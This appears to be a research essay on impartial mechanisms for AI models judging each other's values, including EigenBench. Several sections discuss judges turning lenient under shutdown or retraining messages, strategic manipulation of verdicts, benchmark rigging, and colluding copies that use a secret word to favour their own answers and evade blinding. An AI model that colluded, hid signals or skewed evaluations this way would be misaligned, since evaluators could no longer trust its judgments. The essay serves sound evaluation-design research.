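The random partition ignores every endorsement that one candidate gives another. Fischer and Klimm's *permutation mechanism* wastes fewer of them:

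1. Put the models in random order. The first is the provisional winner, with a count of zero.
2. For each later model, count its endorsements from earlier models, leaving out the provisional winner's. If this count is at least as high as the provisional winner's count, the newcomer replaces it.
3. After a replacement, add the old provisional winner's endorsement to the newcomer's count if it endorsed the newcomer.
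4. The last provisional winner wins.

Suppose the order in our example is C, B, D, A. C starts as the provisional winner. B and C both have a count of zero, so B replaces C. C's endorsement then raises B's count to one. D has no endorsements, so B stays ahead. A has two endorsements, from C and D, so it beats B and wins. B's endorsement of A didn't count, because a model's endorsements count only once it can no longer win. They therefore can't help or harm its own chances.

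Over all 24 orders, the winner averages 2.375 endorsements, compared with 1.97 for the random partition. In general, the mechanism guarantees an average of at least half the highest total, and no impartial lottery can guarantee more. For example, if two models endorse only each other, at least one of them wins with probability at most 1/2. If that model withdraws its endorsement, its chance can't change, but it is now the only model with an endorsement, so the winner's average is at most half the highest total.

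That worst case can occur only if some model endorses no other model. If every model endorses at least one other, the permutation mechanism guarantees at least 7/12 of the highest total, and no impartial lottery can guarantee more than 3/4.

Fischer and Klimm mention as a possible drawback that the mechanism handles ballots one at a time and so can't keep them anonymous. This might matter to people reviewing their colleagues' work, but is less of a problem for AI models. The randomness is a bigger drawback, because two runs on the same verdicts can produce different winners.

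An evaluator might try to remove the randomness by calculating each model's chance of winning and ranking the models by those chances. A model can change its rivals' chances, though not its own, so this ranking is no longer impartial. In our example, B could reduce A's chance by not endorsing it.

These guarantees also assume that models don't cooperate. Alon and colleagues prove that no lottery for choosing k of n models can guarantee more than k/(n − 1) of the best total if it must also prevent pairs of models from gaining by misreporting together. Choosing k models at random already guarantees k/n. For a single winner from a pool of twelve, using the judges' opinions can therefore barely improve the guarantee, from 1/12 to at most 1/11.

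### Letting the number of winners vary

If an evaluator can accept more than one winner, there is a good method that doesn't use randomness. *Impartial nomination correspondences* (Tamura and Ohseto, 2014) proposes *plurality with runners-up* for when each model nominates one other. All models with the most nominations win. If only one model has the most, any model that nominated it and has one nomination fewer also wins, because the two would have tied for first without the runner-up's vote.

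*Optimal Impartial Correspondences* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2023) extends the idea to several endorsements per model. Its rule selects every model that comes first when that model's own endorsements are deleted, with ties broken by a fixed order. In the four-model example, A comes first when its endorsement of B is deleted, so A wins. When B's endorsement of A is deleted, A and B have two endorsements each, so B also wins if the tie-break favours it. Neither C nor D can win.

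Every winner is within one endorsement of the highest total, and no impartial rule can choose only models with the highest total. If no model endorses more than d others, there are at most d + 1 winners. The uncertainty is therefore visible as a shared first place, whereas a lottery would settle it by chance. A shared first place seems better suited to judging values, where a lead of one endorsement means little.

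### Ranking every model

A full ranking gives each place to exactly one model, so moving one model moves another. Holzman and Moulin showed in their work on ranking peers that, with three models, an impartial rule must therefore either always return the same order or fix one model's place and let that model order the other two. So no impartial rule can rank A, B and C in any reasonable way.

Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023), in *Impartial Rank Aggregation*, study larger pools in which every model submits a ranking of all the models, including itself. They prove that impartiality always conflicts with unanimity, even for two models. With three, suppose all submit the order B, C, A. By unanimity, that is the result. The models then switch to A, B, C one at a time:

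1. C switches. By impartiality it stays second, and by unanimity B stays above it, so B is first and A is last.
2. B switches. By impartiality it stays first.
3. A switches. It was not first before, so by impartiality it can't be first now.

But all three have now submitted the ranking A, B, C, so unanimity requires A to come first. The conflict doesn't come from excluding self-judgments, because every ballot covers every pair. It also arises without assuming Arrow's independence condition.

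A weaker requirement, *weak unanimity*, is that if all the models submit the same ranking, that ranking must be the result. Impartial rules can satisfy this in pools of five or more models. In Cembrano and colleagues' method, only three models' rankings count. Any two of them determine the third's place, and all three together determine the places of the rest. The hard part is ensuring that no two models get the same place, which the method does by treating the places as colours in a colouring problem.

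Holzman and Moulin had already used three such leaders for pools of six or more models. They suggest choosing the leaders at random so that every model has an equal chance. Their construction isn't monotonic, so moving up in a judge's ranking can lower a model's final place. In Cembrano and colleagues' basic method, the opinions of models that aren't leaders also have no effect. A refinement for six or more models gives each non-leader some influence, but only over the order of two other models.

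Cembrano and colleagues give a method that is monotonic and lets every model reach every place in pools of four or more. But it uses only one fact from each ballot, namely whether the judge ranks a particular other model above itself. In pools of five or more, every model has a default place, and each judge's answer blocks some of the other places for each of its rivals. At most one other place stays open, and the model moves there if there is one. In their six-model example, with places numbered from 0 to 5, the other judges block places 1, 2, 4 and 5 for the model whose default is 0, so it moves to 3. No one knows whether an impartial, monotonic rule can produce every possible ranking.

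A simpler way to rank a pool also uses a random partition. An evaluator can split six models at random into two groups of three and have each group rank the other. The models in one group fill the first, third and fifth places, and those in the other fill the second, fourth and sixth. A model's judgments then affect only places that it can't occupy, so the ranking is impartial, and it uses every model's opinion of half the pool.

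This method makes the ranking less accurate. Even if all six models agreed on the whole order, it would return that order for only one of the 20 equally likely ways to assign groups to places. The best model would always come first or second, but the third-best would come fifth if the top three were all in the group with the odd-numbered places.

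## Do AI judges change their verdicts when something is at stake?

Impartial rules make a ranking less accurate or more random, so the case for them depends on whether anyone would exploit an ordinary rule. A model could skew its verdicts to raise its own rank. Training that rewards a model for its rank could reinforce judging habits that raise it. A developer could also tailor a model's answers to raise its score, but impartial rules don't prevent this because the model's verdicts need not change.

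### Telling judges what a verdict will do

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges go easier on a model when a bad verdict would harm it. They used 1,520 fixed answers to prompts from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and from MT-Bench, which asks ordinary questions. The answers were split equally between sound answers, subtly harmful or misleading ones, refusals and openly harmful ones. Three judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) labelled the answers safe or unsafe under four system prompts. One prompt mentioned no consequences. Each of the others added one: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

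The largest shift on the safety benchmarks came from DeepSeek-R1, which labelled 33.1% of HarmBench's subtly harmful answers unsafe without the extra message and 23.3% when told that high scores would mean wide release. This is a drop of about 15 answers out of 150. Averaged over all judges, messages and types of answer, the share of "unsafe" verdicts fell by 2.7 percentage points on HarmBench but by only 0.5 on WildGuard.

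Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons on HarmBench and WildGuard went in the lenient direction, but this count includes comparisons where nothing changed. In their detailed results, 30 of 36 comparisons became more lenient on HarmBench, while on WildGuard 16 became more lenient, 13 became stricter and 7 stayed the same. On MT-Bench, the threat of a shutdown made all three judges label refusals unsafe *more* often (DeepSeek-V3 went from 55% to 66%), the opposite of what would protect the threatened model.

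The experiment also had no message of similar length about something harmless, so it shows that extra text in the prompt can change verdicts, but not that the consequences caused the change. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences in 4,560 judgments, which Gupta and colleagues take as evidence that the bias is invisible. They may be right, but the keywords included "consequence" and "production", which would probably turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful answers, so the search itself may have failed.

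The judges had no stake of their own in the verdicts, and strategy-proofness is about judges that have one. Equal leniency towards every model would also cancel out in EigenBench, because its judges compare answers instead of passing or failing them.

### Bias or strategy?

A judge may be lenient just because it tends to avoid giving bad news, not because it is pursuing a goal. *Peer preservation in LLMs* found that models were no more protective of an AI that a low score would harm than of a human employee. A strategic judge would change its verdicts when, and only when, doing so served its interests.

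*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a test that separates profitable manipulation from false votes that gain nothing. For each of 600 small elections, a program works out the result of an honest vote and every false vote that would give the voter a better result. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulates something closer to mutual judging, with 50 AI agents that submit papers and review each other's. A reviewer can report its honest score or, where the rules allow, a score two levels lower for a rival's paper. It faces a 1% chance of an audit and a two-round suspension if caught. But the instructions give the agents their goal and offer them the false score, so the simulation tests whether a model takes an opportunity it is given, while a model judging kindness would first have to notice the opportunity.

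Some evidence suggests that models vote fairly even in open competition. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) had four models debate, vote on whose proposal was worst and eliminate the loser. Claude Opus 4 usually went out first and Grok 4 second, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. This roughly matched the models' positions on a public leaderboard, whereas strategic voters would have tried to remove their strongest rivals. With only four models, the result is suggestive at most.

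The results of experiments with authors' names also look more like bias than strategy. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false names shifted preferences by up to 50 percentage points. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, even when Gemini was the judge, whereas a self-interested judge wouldn't favor a competitor.

Newer judges show smaller and less regular effects. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon mark four of his own documents from 0 to 10 under six filenames, 152 times for each combination. Compared with a neutral filename, a rival's name raised Claude's marks by 0.28 points on average and lowered Gemini's by 0.18. Only Gemini gave higher average marks under its own family's name than under its rivals' names, by 0.05 points. Effects on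 individual documents were larger and varied in direction. Claude marked one text 0.75 points higher under its own name than under its rivals' names, and another 0.56 points lower.

A label can also raise some marks and lower others. When Chae and colleagues had ten judges mark research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall marks by 0.20 points compared with "another language model", but lowered marks for feasibility by 0.12. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), prestigious author names made no difference to two AI reviewers. One gave average scores of 7.43 without names, 7.44 with prestigious names and 7.38 with obscure ones.

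### Judges who hear other opinions

Some evaluations let models discuss an answer before a judge rates it. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) measured how this affects the rating. A model answered a question, read six opinions attributed to named people and answered again. Judges then rated the same final answer with and without seeing those opinions.

Seeing a discussion moved the judges' ratings in opposite directions. On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B rated answers higher when shown six correct opinions and lower when shown six wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen 2.5 7B barely reacted. Perhaps some judges rate an answer higher when it appears beside bad ones, while others give lower ratings to everything in a bad discussion. Changing the panel of judges could therefore reverse the effect of showing them the discussion.

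The opinions also changed the answers. On the same benchmark, a classifier estimated that the models' average support for a particular false claim rose from 14% without other opinions to 33% after six people had endorsed the claim. If judges are as easily swayed, discussion would make their verdicts less independent, so a majority of them would be weaker evidence. EigenBench avoids this because its judges don't see each other's opinions.

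### Training a model on its rank

A model can come to judge strategically without any reasoning about the ranking. Suppose a developer repeatedly adjusts a model and keeps the changes that raise its eigenvector score. If the model's verdicts affect that score, this process will favour verdicts that raise it.

A model can raise its score far more by how it judges itself than by how it judges others. So if self-judgments count, training would mostly teach a model to recognise and prefer its own answers.

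A developer who doesn't want this can take the verdicts from a frozen earlier version of the model during training, so that the reward doesn't depend on how the new version judges. But training will still adapt the model's answers to the judges' preferences, including the faulty ones. Guerra and colleagues warn that a judge whose ratings depend on other agents' opinions may pass that dependence on to the model it helps train.

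### How hard is it for a developer to rig a ranking?

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who trains a model on some of a benchmark's datasets to get it to the top of the overall ranking. The paper treats each dataset as a voter that ranks the models. Training on a dataset moves the model to first place in that dataset's ranking and leaves the other models in the same order, just as a bribed voter might move one candidate up the ballot.

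They prove that finding the cheapest set of datasets is NP-hard under the Borda count and under *mean win rate*, which averages the share of models that a model matches or beats on each dataset. This means that no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP. It offers little protection in practice, because standard software found the exact answer for two real benchmarks. The table shows how many datasets the median model would need:

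| Rule | MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority on each pair | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Averaging is easy to exploit because a huge gain on one dataset can make up for small deficits on many others. Under mean win rate, a higher score on a dataset helps a model only by moving it past models ranked above it on that dataset.

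Models near the top are the most likely to cheat, and for them the differences between the rules are less clear. On MMLU, two models besides the leader could reach first place by training on at most five subjects if scores are averaged, but none could under mean win rate or majority voting. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks would be enough for about 1% of models under averaging, 0.5% under mean win rate and 0.3% under majority voting. Gordienko and colleagues assume that training gives a perfect score on the chosen datasets and has no effect on the others, which favours the cheating model.

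With AI judges, a developer would try to win over the judges instead of tuning a model to datasets. Suppose ten models judge each other, and every judge gives A 0.25 of its trust, B 0.15 and the other eight 0.075 each. B's developer tunes its answers until some judges give B 0.9 and divide the rest in the old proportions. B needs two such judges to overtake A under a plain average, and six under the Borda count, because each judge can only move B from second place to first. Under the eigenvector rule, B needs only one judge if that judge is A, whose opinion has the most weight. B's score then rises to 0.304 and A's falls to 0.205. So a rule that gives better judges more weight also shows a developer which judges to target.

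Tuning isn't always cheating, though. Training on a constitution may actually make a model kinder, whereas training on MMLU's questions makes it look more knowledgeable than it is. Tuning becomes rigging when the model improves only on the test scenarios, or learns only behavior that the judges rate highly but that doesn't fit the constitution. Testing with new scenarios and with judges the developer hasn't trained against would help to tell the difference.

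### Can blinding replace strategy-proofness?

Hiding which model wrote an answer makes it hard for a judge to favour or punish a particular model. This blinding is also easy to implement and doesn't restrict the combining rule, so EigenBench and *Agents-as-Peers* both use it. But it doesn't remove any clues to the author in the answer itself.

Popov ran a second study with 90 texts by models from the three judges' families. Under a neutral filename, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its own family's texts 0.34 points more than its general severity and the texts' general quality would predict, Gemini 4 Argon gave its own 0.55 more, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave its own 0.28 less. Labelling these texts with the judge's own family name instead of a rival's had much less effect than the text itself, changing the marks by only 0.02 points for GPT and Claude and 0.16 for Gemini.

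Even choices without any prose can identify a model. When Chae and colleagues had models pick story ingredients from a fixed list, a simple classifier used the picks to name the right model out of ten 50.7% of the time. The judges showed no clear sign of using this information, but training on rank could teach them to. Copies of a model could also agree on a secret signal. An evaluator could have another model rewrite every answer in a neutral style, but kindness is partly a matter of tone, so this could remove some of what the judges are supposed to assess.

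A judge can carry out some manipulations without knowing which model wrote which response. In the earlier example, B overtook A by moving some of its trust to C. B could have done this by tossing a coin for every verdict, which would split its trust evenly between A and C. The evaluator would see verdicts that could also come from a judge that honestly finds the two models hard to tell apart.

Blinding therefore makes it harder for a model to favour particular models, but does not guarantee that it cannot influence its own rank. Blinding is probably adequate for models that have not been trained to rank highly, since they have so far shown little sign of judging strategically. If rank becomes a training reward, impartiality or outside judges become more important.

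### Paying judges for honesty

*Peer prediction* takes another approach and gives judges a reason to be honest. It scores a report by how much it helps to predict someone else's report, so it needs no answer key. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely participant t's answer is, first without and then with participant s's answer. For each such prediction, s earns

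log P(t's answer | s's answer) − log P(t's answer).

If s's answer raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, s earns log 1.6, or 0.47. If it lowers the probability to 0.2, s loses 0.92.

Under this scheme, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else is honest, no participant expects to gain by lying. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. The theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how the answers are related. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for participants with different beliefs, if the pool is large and everyone's beliefs come from the same population.

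In the main experiment, the researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on direct judgments from a model with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In a separate test, direct judging did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold.

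The method has weaknesses even on factual questions. With Mistral 7B as the expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that participants' beliefs differ less in science and mathematics, which would bring those subjects closer to the theorem's assumption.

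For values, beliefs can differ for good reasons. Suppose nine judges rate a comforting answer as kinder than a frank one, and a tenth disagrees. The expert gives a 70% chance that any other judge prefers the comforting answer, rising to 85% if the tenth judge reports the same preference and falling to 35% if it reports the opposite. The tenth judge's reward is −0.69 if it reports honestly and 0.19 if it repeats the majority's view. If it can tell that it is in the minority, it can get a higher reward by lying, and training on this reward would teach it to lie.

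Rewarding agreement also faces Nordfors's objection that, outside questions of fact, judges may agree because they share a convention rather than because they recognise a truth. They may even agree about something irrelevant. If judges can tell which answer is longer more reliably than which is kinder, they could all get a higher reward by choosing the longer one. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only reports based on each judge's own opinion, not on features that all the judges can see.

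Peer prediction is easier to defend for the factual parts of a constitution, such as whether an answer mentioned a known danger or included a promise that couldn't be kept. Judges could earn rewards for reporting these facts without being penalized for an unusual view of how much such failures matter.

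## Should copies and relatives of one model each get a vote?

Peer prediction rewards a judge whose reports help predict another judge's, and copies of one model predict each other very well. But their agreement is one opinion reported twice, so it adds less evidence than agreement between two separately trained models. Both cases can produce the same trust matrix, so anonymity requires a rule to treat them alike, even though an evaluator would want to count the copies as one judge and the separately trained models as two.

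An anonymous rule can still be clone-robust in a narrow sense by merging any models that give and receive identical judgments. But it would also merge separate models whose judgments happened to match, and it would miss copies that differed slightly. Even exact copies would differ slightly in practice, because a model's answers and verdicts vary from run to run.

### What a second copy does

Suppose a second copy of C joins the three-model example and judges as C does, and every judge splits C's old share equally between the two copies. The eigenvector rule is invariant to splitting, so the copies' combined score stays at 0.286. Under a plain average, their combined score rises from 0.30 to 0.35, because C's high score for itself now counts in two rows of four instead of one of three. A falls from 0.367 and B from 0.333, both to 0.325.

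Splitting the share protects the other models but harms the copied one. If A entered twice, each copy would have an eigenvector score of 0.190, and A would drop from first place to last.

EigenBench doesn't split shares. In a Bradley–Terry fit without ties, each copy gets C's full strength, and only then does each row get rescaled to sum to 1. Judge A's row becomes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) divided by 1.2. The scores are now 0.2545 for A, 0.25 for each copy of C and 0.2455 for B, so B falls behind C although no judge has changed its mind about either. A third copy reverses the whole order:

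| Eigenvector scores | A | B | Each C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One C | 0.381 | 0.333 | 0.286 |
| Two copies | 0.255 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| Three copies | 0.181 | 0.187 | 0.211 |
| One C, self-judgments excluded | 0.357 | 0.375 | 0.268 |
| Two copies, self-judgments excluded | 0.230 | 0.254 | 0.258 |

The last two rows show that excluding self-judgments increases the advantage of copying. C can no longer support itself, but each copy can support the other, so one extra copy moves C from last place to first.

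### Why anonymous rules are open to fake identities

Computer scientists studied this problem in file-sharing networks and online markets, where anyone can open extra, fake accounts, called sybils. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric rule can resist sybils. A rule is symmetric, or anonymous in the sense used here, if its scores don't depend on the participants' names.

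The theorem has three further conditions:

- The rule doesn't always rank everyone equally.
- A participant can create fake identities, decide whom they endorse and divide the endorsements it has received among them, but it can't increase the total it receives from others.
- The participant gains if any of its identities draws level with someone who used to rank above it.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose C ranks below A. C creates a fake counterpart for every model in the pool and has the fakes endorse each other exactly as the real models do. The graph now has two identical halves with no arrows between them. Swapping the halves changes only the labels, so the rule must give A and the fake A the same score. C controls the fake A, so one of its identities now ties with a model that used to rank above it. Loiseau (2016) adds in the lecture slides *Network Economics* that the result holds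 even if each participant can create only one fake.

This particular attack wouldn't work on EigenBench. Its judges compare answers from the whole pool, so the real models would also judge the fakes, and a fake A would have to write answers as good as A's. An evaluator also chooses which models to admit, whereas a file-sharing network has to accept anyone who joins. But the theorem's second condition is stricter than EigenBench's procedure, because it requires C's identities to share the approval that C received, while in EigenBench each copy receives its own.

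### Anchoring the scores in a trusted judge

Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric rules resist fake identities. These rules measure reputation from the viewpoint of a particular participant, whom the fakes can't replace.

One of Loiseau's two examples is the *max-flow* rule, which treats each arrow as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust, and scores a model by how much can flow to it from the trusted judge. However many identities C creates, they can't receive more than flows in from outside, so none of them can score higher than C did. But C can still overtake a rival if some of the rival's flow passes through C. It can cut off that flow by receiving trust under one identity and endorsing the rival under another, unconnected one.

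*PathRank*, which ranks models by the length of the shortest path from the trusted judge, prevents this too. If A ranks above C, the shortest path to A can't pass through C, because A would then be further away than C. C's fakes therefore can't make A's path longer, and they can't be closer to the trusted judge than C was. But the rule ignores everything except one path to each model. If the trusted judge rates every model itself, and stronger trust means a shorter arrow, PathRank will mostly repeat that judge's own ranking.

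A milder form of anchoring keeps the eigenvector rule but reserves part of the total weight for trusted judges. EigenTrust, the 2003 method for file-sharing networks that is the source of EigenBench's eigenvector step, reserves weight for a set of pre-trusted participants. EigenBench's standard version leaves them out. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) lists EigenTrust as limiting the damage from fake identities without being sybilproof.

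The limit can be loose. Suppose C's copies give all their trust to each other, while every other judge, including the trusted ones, gives them a total of 0.2 of its trust. Without an anchor, the copies get the entire score. If trusted judges hold 15% of the weight, the copies get 62.5%, and even if trusted judges hold half, the copies get 33%.

Liu, Parkes and Seuken make a similar change to Hopcroft and Sheldon's hitting-time rule in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*. Liu and colleagues found that participants could still gain significantly from fake identities under the original rule, and introduced a version that measures hitting times from a particular participant's viewpoint.

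Anchoring also has drawbacks. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) notes that a version of PageRank anchored in a trusted page favours pages close to that page. In a ranking of values, anchoring would favour models that read the constitution as the trusted judge does. If the trusted judge is itself a candidate, the rule is no longer anonymous, because it doesn't treat all the candidates alike. An outside judge avoids this problem, but someone has to justify the choice of judge.

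### A test with a secret word

Chang and colleagues tested how EigenBench handles colluding copies. They named the test after the greenbeard effect, an idea from evolutionary biology in which a gene gives its carriers a visible trait and makes them help others who have it. They started with three ordinary personas (neutral, corporate and Taoist) and added up to five identical greenbeards, all running on GPT-4.1 Mini. They instructed each greenbeard to include the word "plebeian" in every answer and, as a judge, to prefer any answer that contained it. If both answers or neither had the word, the greenbeard was to judge by the constitution.

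The greenbeards' scores rose rapidly as their number grew. The three original personas' scores hardly changed, even when the greenbeards were a majority. But the researchers held the average of those three scores fixed, so the originals kept their positions relative to each other but may still have lost out to the greenbeards.

Chang and colleagues report that the greenbeards didn't always obey the instruction to prefer their own kind, but don't say why. One likely reason is that their instructions conflicted. After the text about the secret word, each judge was also told to consider which answer best fitted the constitution. It then read reflections on that question and had to answer it.

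The researchers expect that, with a more forceful prompt, greenbeards would dominate the ranking once they became a majority. Under the eigenvector rule, they might dominate even as a minority. Suppose two greenbeards join the three personas, and each persona judges fairly, giving a fifth of its trust to each of the five models. If the greenbeards give 90% of their trust to themselves and each other, they end up with 80% of the total score, or 0.4 each, while each persona scores 0.067. A plain average would give the greenbeards 60%. The eigenvector rule gives them more because each round of weighting increases the influence of the judges that favour them.

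The test used a prompt to induce behaviour that training could induce less visibly. An evaluator could look for words or phrases that make some judges, but not others, more likely to favour an answer, though a signal in style or structure would be harder to find.

### Relatives that aren't copies

Developers rarely enter the same model twice, but they often have several models in a pool. Chang and colleagues' pool of 37 models included six from OpenAI and only one each from Microsoft and Baidu. Models from one developer may share training data, methods and mistakes, so their verdicts may partly duplicate each other.

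In Chang and colleagues' results, Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 1530 to 1543 when Claude 3.5 Haiku joined its pool. This is probably an effect of the scale rather than evidence that relatives help each other. The researchers fixed only the average score of the four original models, so Sonnet's score still depended on the average of the whole pool. Haiku's score of 1420 lowered that average, which alone would raise Sonnet's score by about 12 points. Haiku's own score was 7 points lower in the pool with Sonnet, and the scale would account for a drop of about 10.

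Other evidence of family favouritism is mixed. Popov's GPT and Gemini judges showed it, for example, but the Claude judge did the opposite.

Shared errors may matter more than favouritism, and they don't stop at the boundaries between developers. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, for example, came from seven families. If every pair of n judges has the same correlation ρ, their number of effective votes is

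n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine judges are worth two votes if their correlation, ρ, is about 0.44. With the same correlation, one judge from each of the seven families would be worth 1.93, so removing the relatives would make the panel smaller without making it much more independent. Judgments of kindness may be more or less correlated than the judgments in that experiment.

Correlation between judges is also harder to interpret when they judge values. If a question has a known answer, an evaluator can check whether two judges make the same mistakes or are both right. If two judges both call a response cruel, they could agree because they share training data or because the response is obviously cruel.

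### One vote per developer

An evaluator can average the rows of each developer's models and count the result as one ballot. In the three-model example with two copies of C, this restores the order A, B, C under a plain average. It also restores that order under the eigenvector rule if the joint ballot's weight depends on the average score of the developer's models. If the weight depended on their total score, developers would again benefit from adding copies.

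This method respects unanimity if self-judgments count, because averaging rows that all favour j over k can't reverse the order.

The rule weakens anonymity. Each of OpenAI's six models in the pool of 37 would have a sixth of the voting power of Microsoft's Phi 4, and a model's influence would change if another company bought its developer. The rule still treats developers alike, and models from the same developer alike, but it needs information that isn't in the trust matrix.

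That information can be unclear. The same pool included DeepSeek R1T Chimera, which the German company TNG made by merging two DeepSeek models. A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a rival's model, so models with different names can be related. Conversely, a single model can judge in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku interpreted kindness differently under different historical personas, and averaging such ballots would hide those differences.

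The method also corrects only for the copies' votes. The copies are still candidates, so they take trust from the other models, and may take more from A than from B. To prevent this, the evaluator can compare other developers' models with only one copy in the pool at a time.

### Less weight for judges that agree

Instead of asking who made a model, an evaluator can measure how similar its verdicts are to those of the other judges. One simple method is to give judge i the weight

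w_i = 1 / Σ_k s_ik,

where s_ik is the similarity between judges i and k, from 0 for unrelated verdicts to 1 for identical ones. The sum includes the judge itself, so a judge unlike any other has a weight of 1, and two identical judges have half a vote each.

This method needs no list of developers, so it preserves anonymity. Like one vote per developer, it respects unanimity if self-judgments count. It can also detect relationships that company names don't reveal, such as when one model was trained on another's outputs.

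Giving similar judges less weight penalizes shared competence as well as shared mistakes. Suppose nine careful judges have a similarity of 0.8 with each other, and a tenth misreads the constitution and has a similarity of 0 with all of them. Each careful judge gets a weight of 0.135, so the nine together have 1.22 votes and the tenth has 1, which is 45% of the total.

A developer could exploit this by making its copies disagree on pairs it doesn't care about, so that they look independent but can still vote together on its own models. A correlation measured only on pairs from other developers would not reflect this coordination.

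### No verdicts within a family

A third remedy is to exclude each model's judgments of all models from its own developer, including itself. In the example with two copies of C, this gives B 0.342, A 0.310 and each copy of C 0.174, which restores the order the models had with one C and no self-judgments.

Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, study when ignoring interested judges is enough to make the others honest. In their model, a planner has to choose one person who has a yes-or-no property, such as being needy. Everyone in the group knows who has it, but the planner doesn't. Each person most wants to be chosen, and otherwise prefers a friend to a neutral person and a neutral person to an enemy.

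If the planner knows who is neutral towards whom, it can count only neutral judges' verdicts. A candidate drops out if any judge neutral towards it says it lacks the property. Otherwise, its chance of winning is 1 divided by the number of candidates, including itself, that are approved by every judge neutral towards both them and it. A judge's verdicts can't change its own chance of winning or those of its friends and enemies, so nobody gains by lying. If every two candidates share a neutral judge, the winner always has the property when any candidate does.

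If models from the same developer are friends and all others are neutral, this condition requires at least three developers, since a third must judge between the other two. If models from different developers are enemies, there are no neutral judges. Bloch and colleagues have another rule for this case, which assumes that a judge has no reason to favor one of its enemies over another. One designated candidate wins if no other does, and only that candidate's enemies can judge. Any two other candidates must share an enemy among these judges, which requires at least four developers.

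These rules would be fragile with real AI judges, because a single negative verdict eliminates a candidate. Suppose a pool has four developers with three models each, and every judge independently has a 5% chance of wrongly calling a kind model unkind. Then at least one of the nine judges from other developers will eliminate a given kind model 37% of the time. Bloch and colleagues prove that if the planner doesn't know who is friends with whom, no rule can both make honesty safe and always choose someone with the property. An evaluator that overlooks a relationship between two models is partly in the planner's position.

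Barring models from judging their own family requires a list of families, as one vote per developer does, so it gives up full anonymity. It also gives up unanimity, as excluding self-judgments does. With three developers, whole families can form the same unanimous cycle that three models can, however many models each developer has.

Excluding all verdicts within a family also increases the reward for severe marking. Suppose a pool has twelve models, four from each of three developers, and one developer's models give marks 4 points lower than everyone else's. The severe models gain 0.36 points on the others if only self-judgments are excluded, but 2 points if all verdicts within a family are excluded, the same as in a pool with one model from each developer.

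## Should models with better values have more say about values?

Eigenvector weighting gives more weight to judges that score higher themselves, unlike corrections for copies and families, which adjust for a judge's resemblance to other judges. When EigenBench ranked eight models on kindness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1551 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 1435, so Gemini's judgments counted almost twice as much as Llama's. This is fair only if better-behaved models are also better judges, as Chang and colleagues assume.

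### Where the idea comes from

Chang and colleagues took their inspiration from *Eigenmorality*, a 2014 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It starts with a circular definition of a moral person as someone who cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. Aaronson's student Tyler Singer-Clark applied this definition to programs playing the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. In any single round, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Singer-Clark recorded how often each program cooperated with each other program and used the main eigenvector of that table as the morality scores.

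The results depended on how he scored defection. The program that always cooperated came first when defection earned nothing, but fell below the median when defection counted as negative cooperation, so that punishing bad players earned credit. In *Plato at the Googleplex*, Rebecca Goldstein has Plato make the point that choosing between such versions is already a moral choice, so no version can be the foundation of morality. Aaronson agrees, but replies that Google's ranking isn't the foundation of importance either, and people still find it useful.

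Aaronson's players gain credit for how they treat others, and more credit if those others are good, whereas EigenBench's models gain credit when others approve of their answers and none for judging well. The post also sketches an "eigendemocracy", in which people say whom they trust on a topic and the most trusted have the most say. Trusting someone in this way means endorsing their judgment, so neither of Aaronson's schemes has to assume that those who behave well also judge well.

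### Do well-behaved models judge well?

Chang and colleagues seem right to trust the premise more for kindness than for plainspokenness. To answer kindly, a model has to notice what a person needs, which also helps it assess another model's answer. But a model that hedges can probably still notice hedging in other models' answers. A ranking on plainspokenness would then give blunt models extra votes without their being better judges of it.

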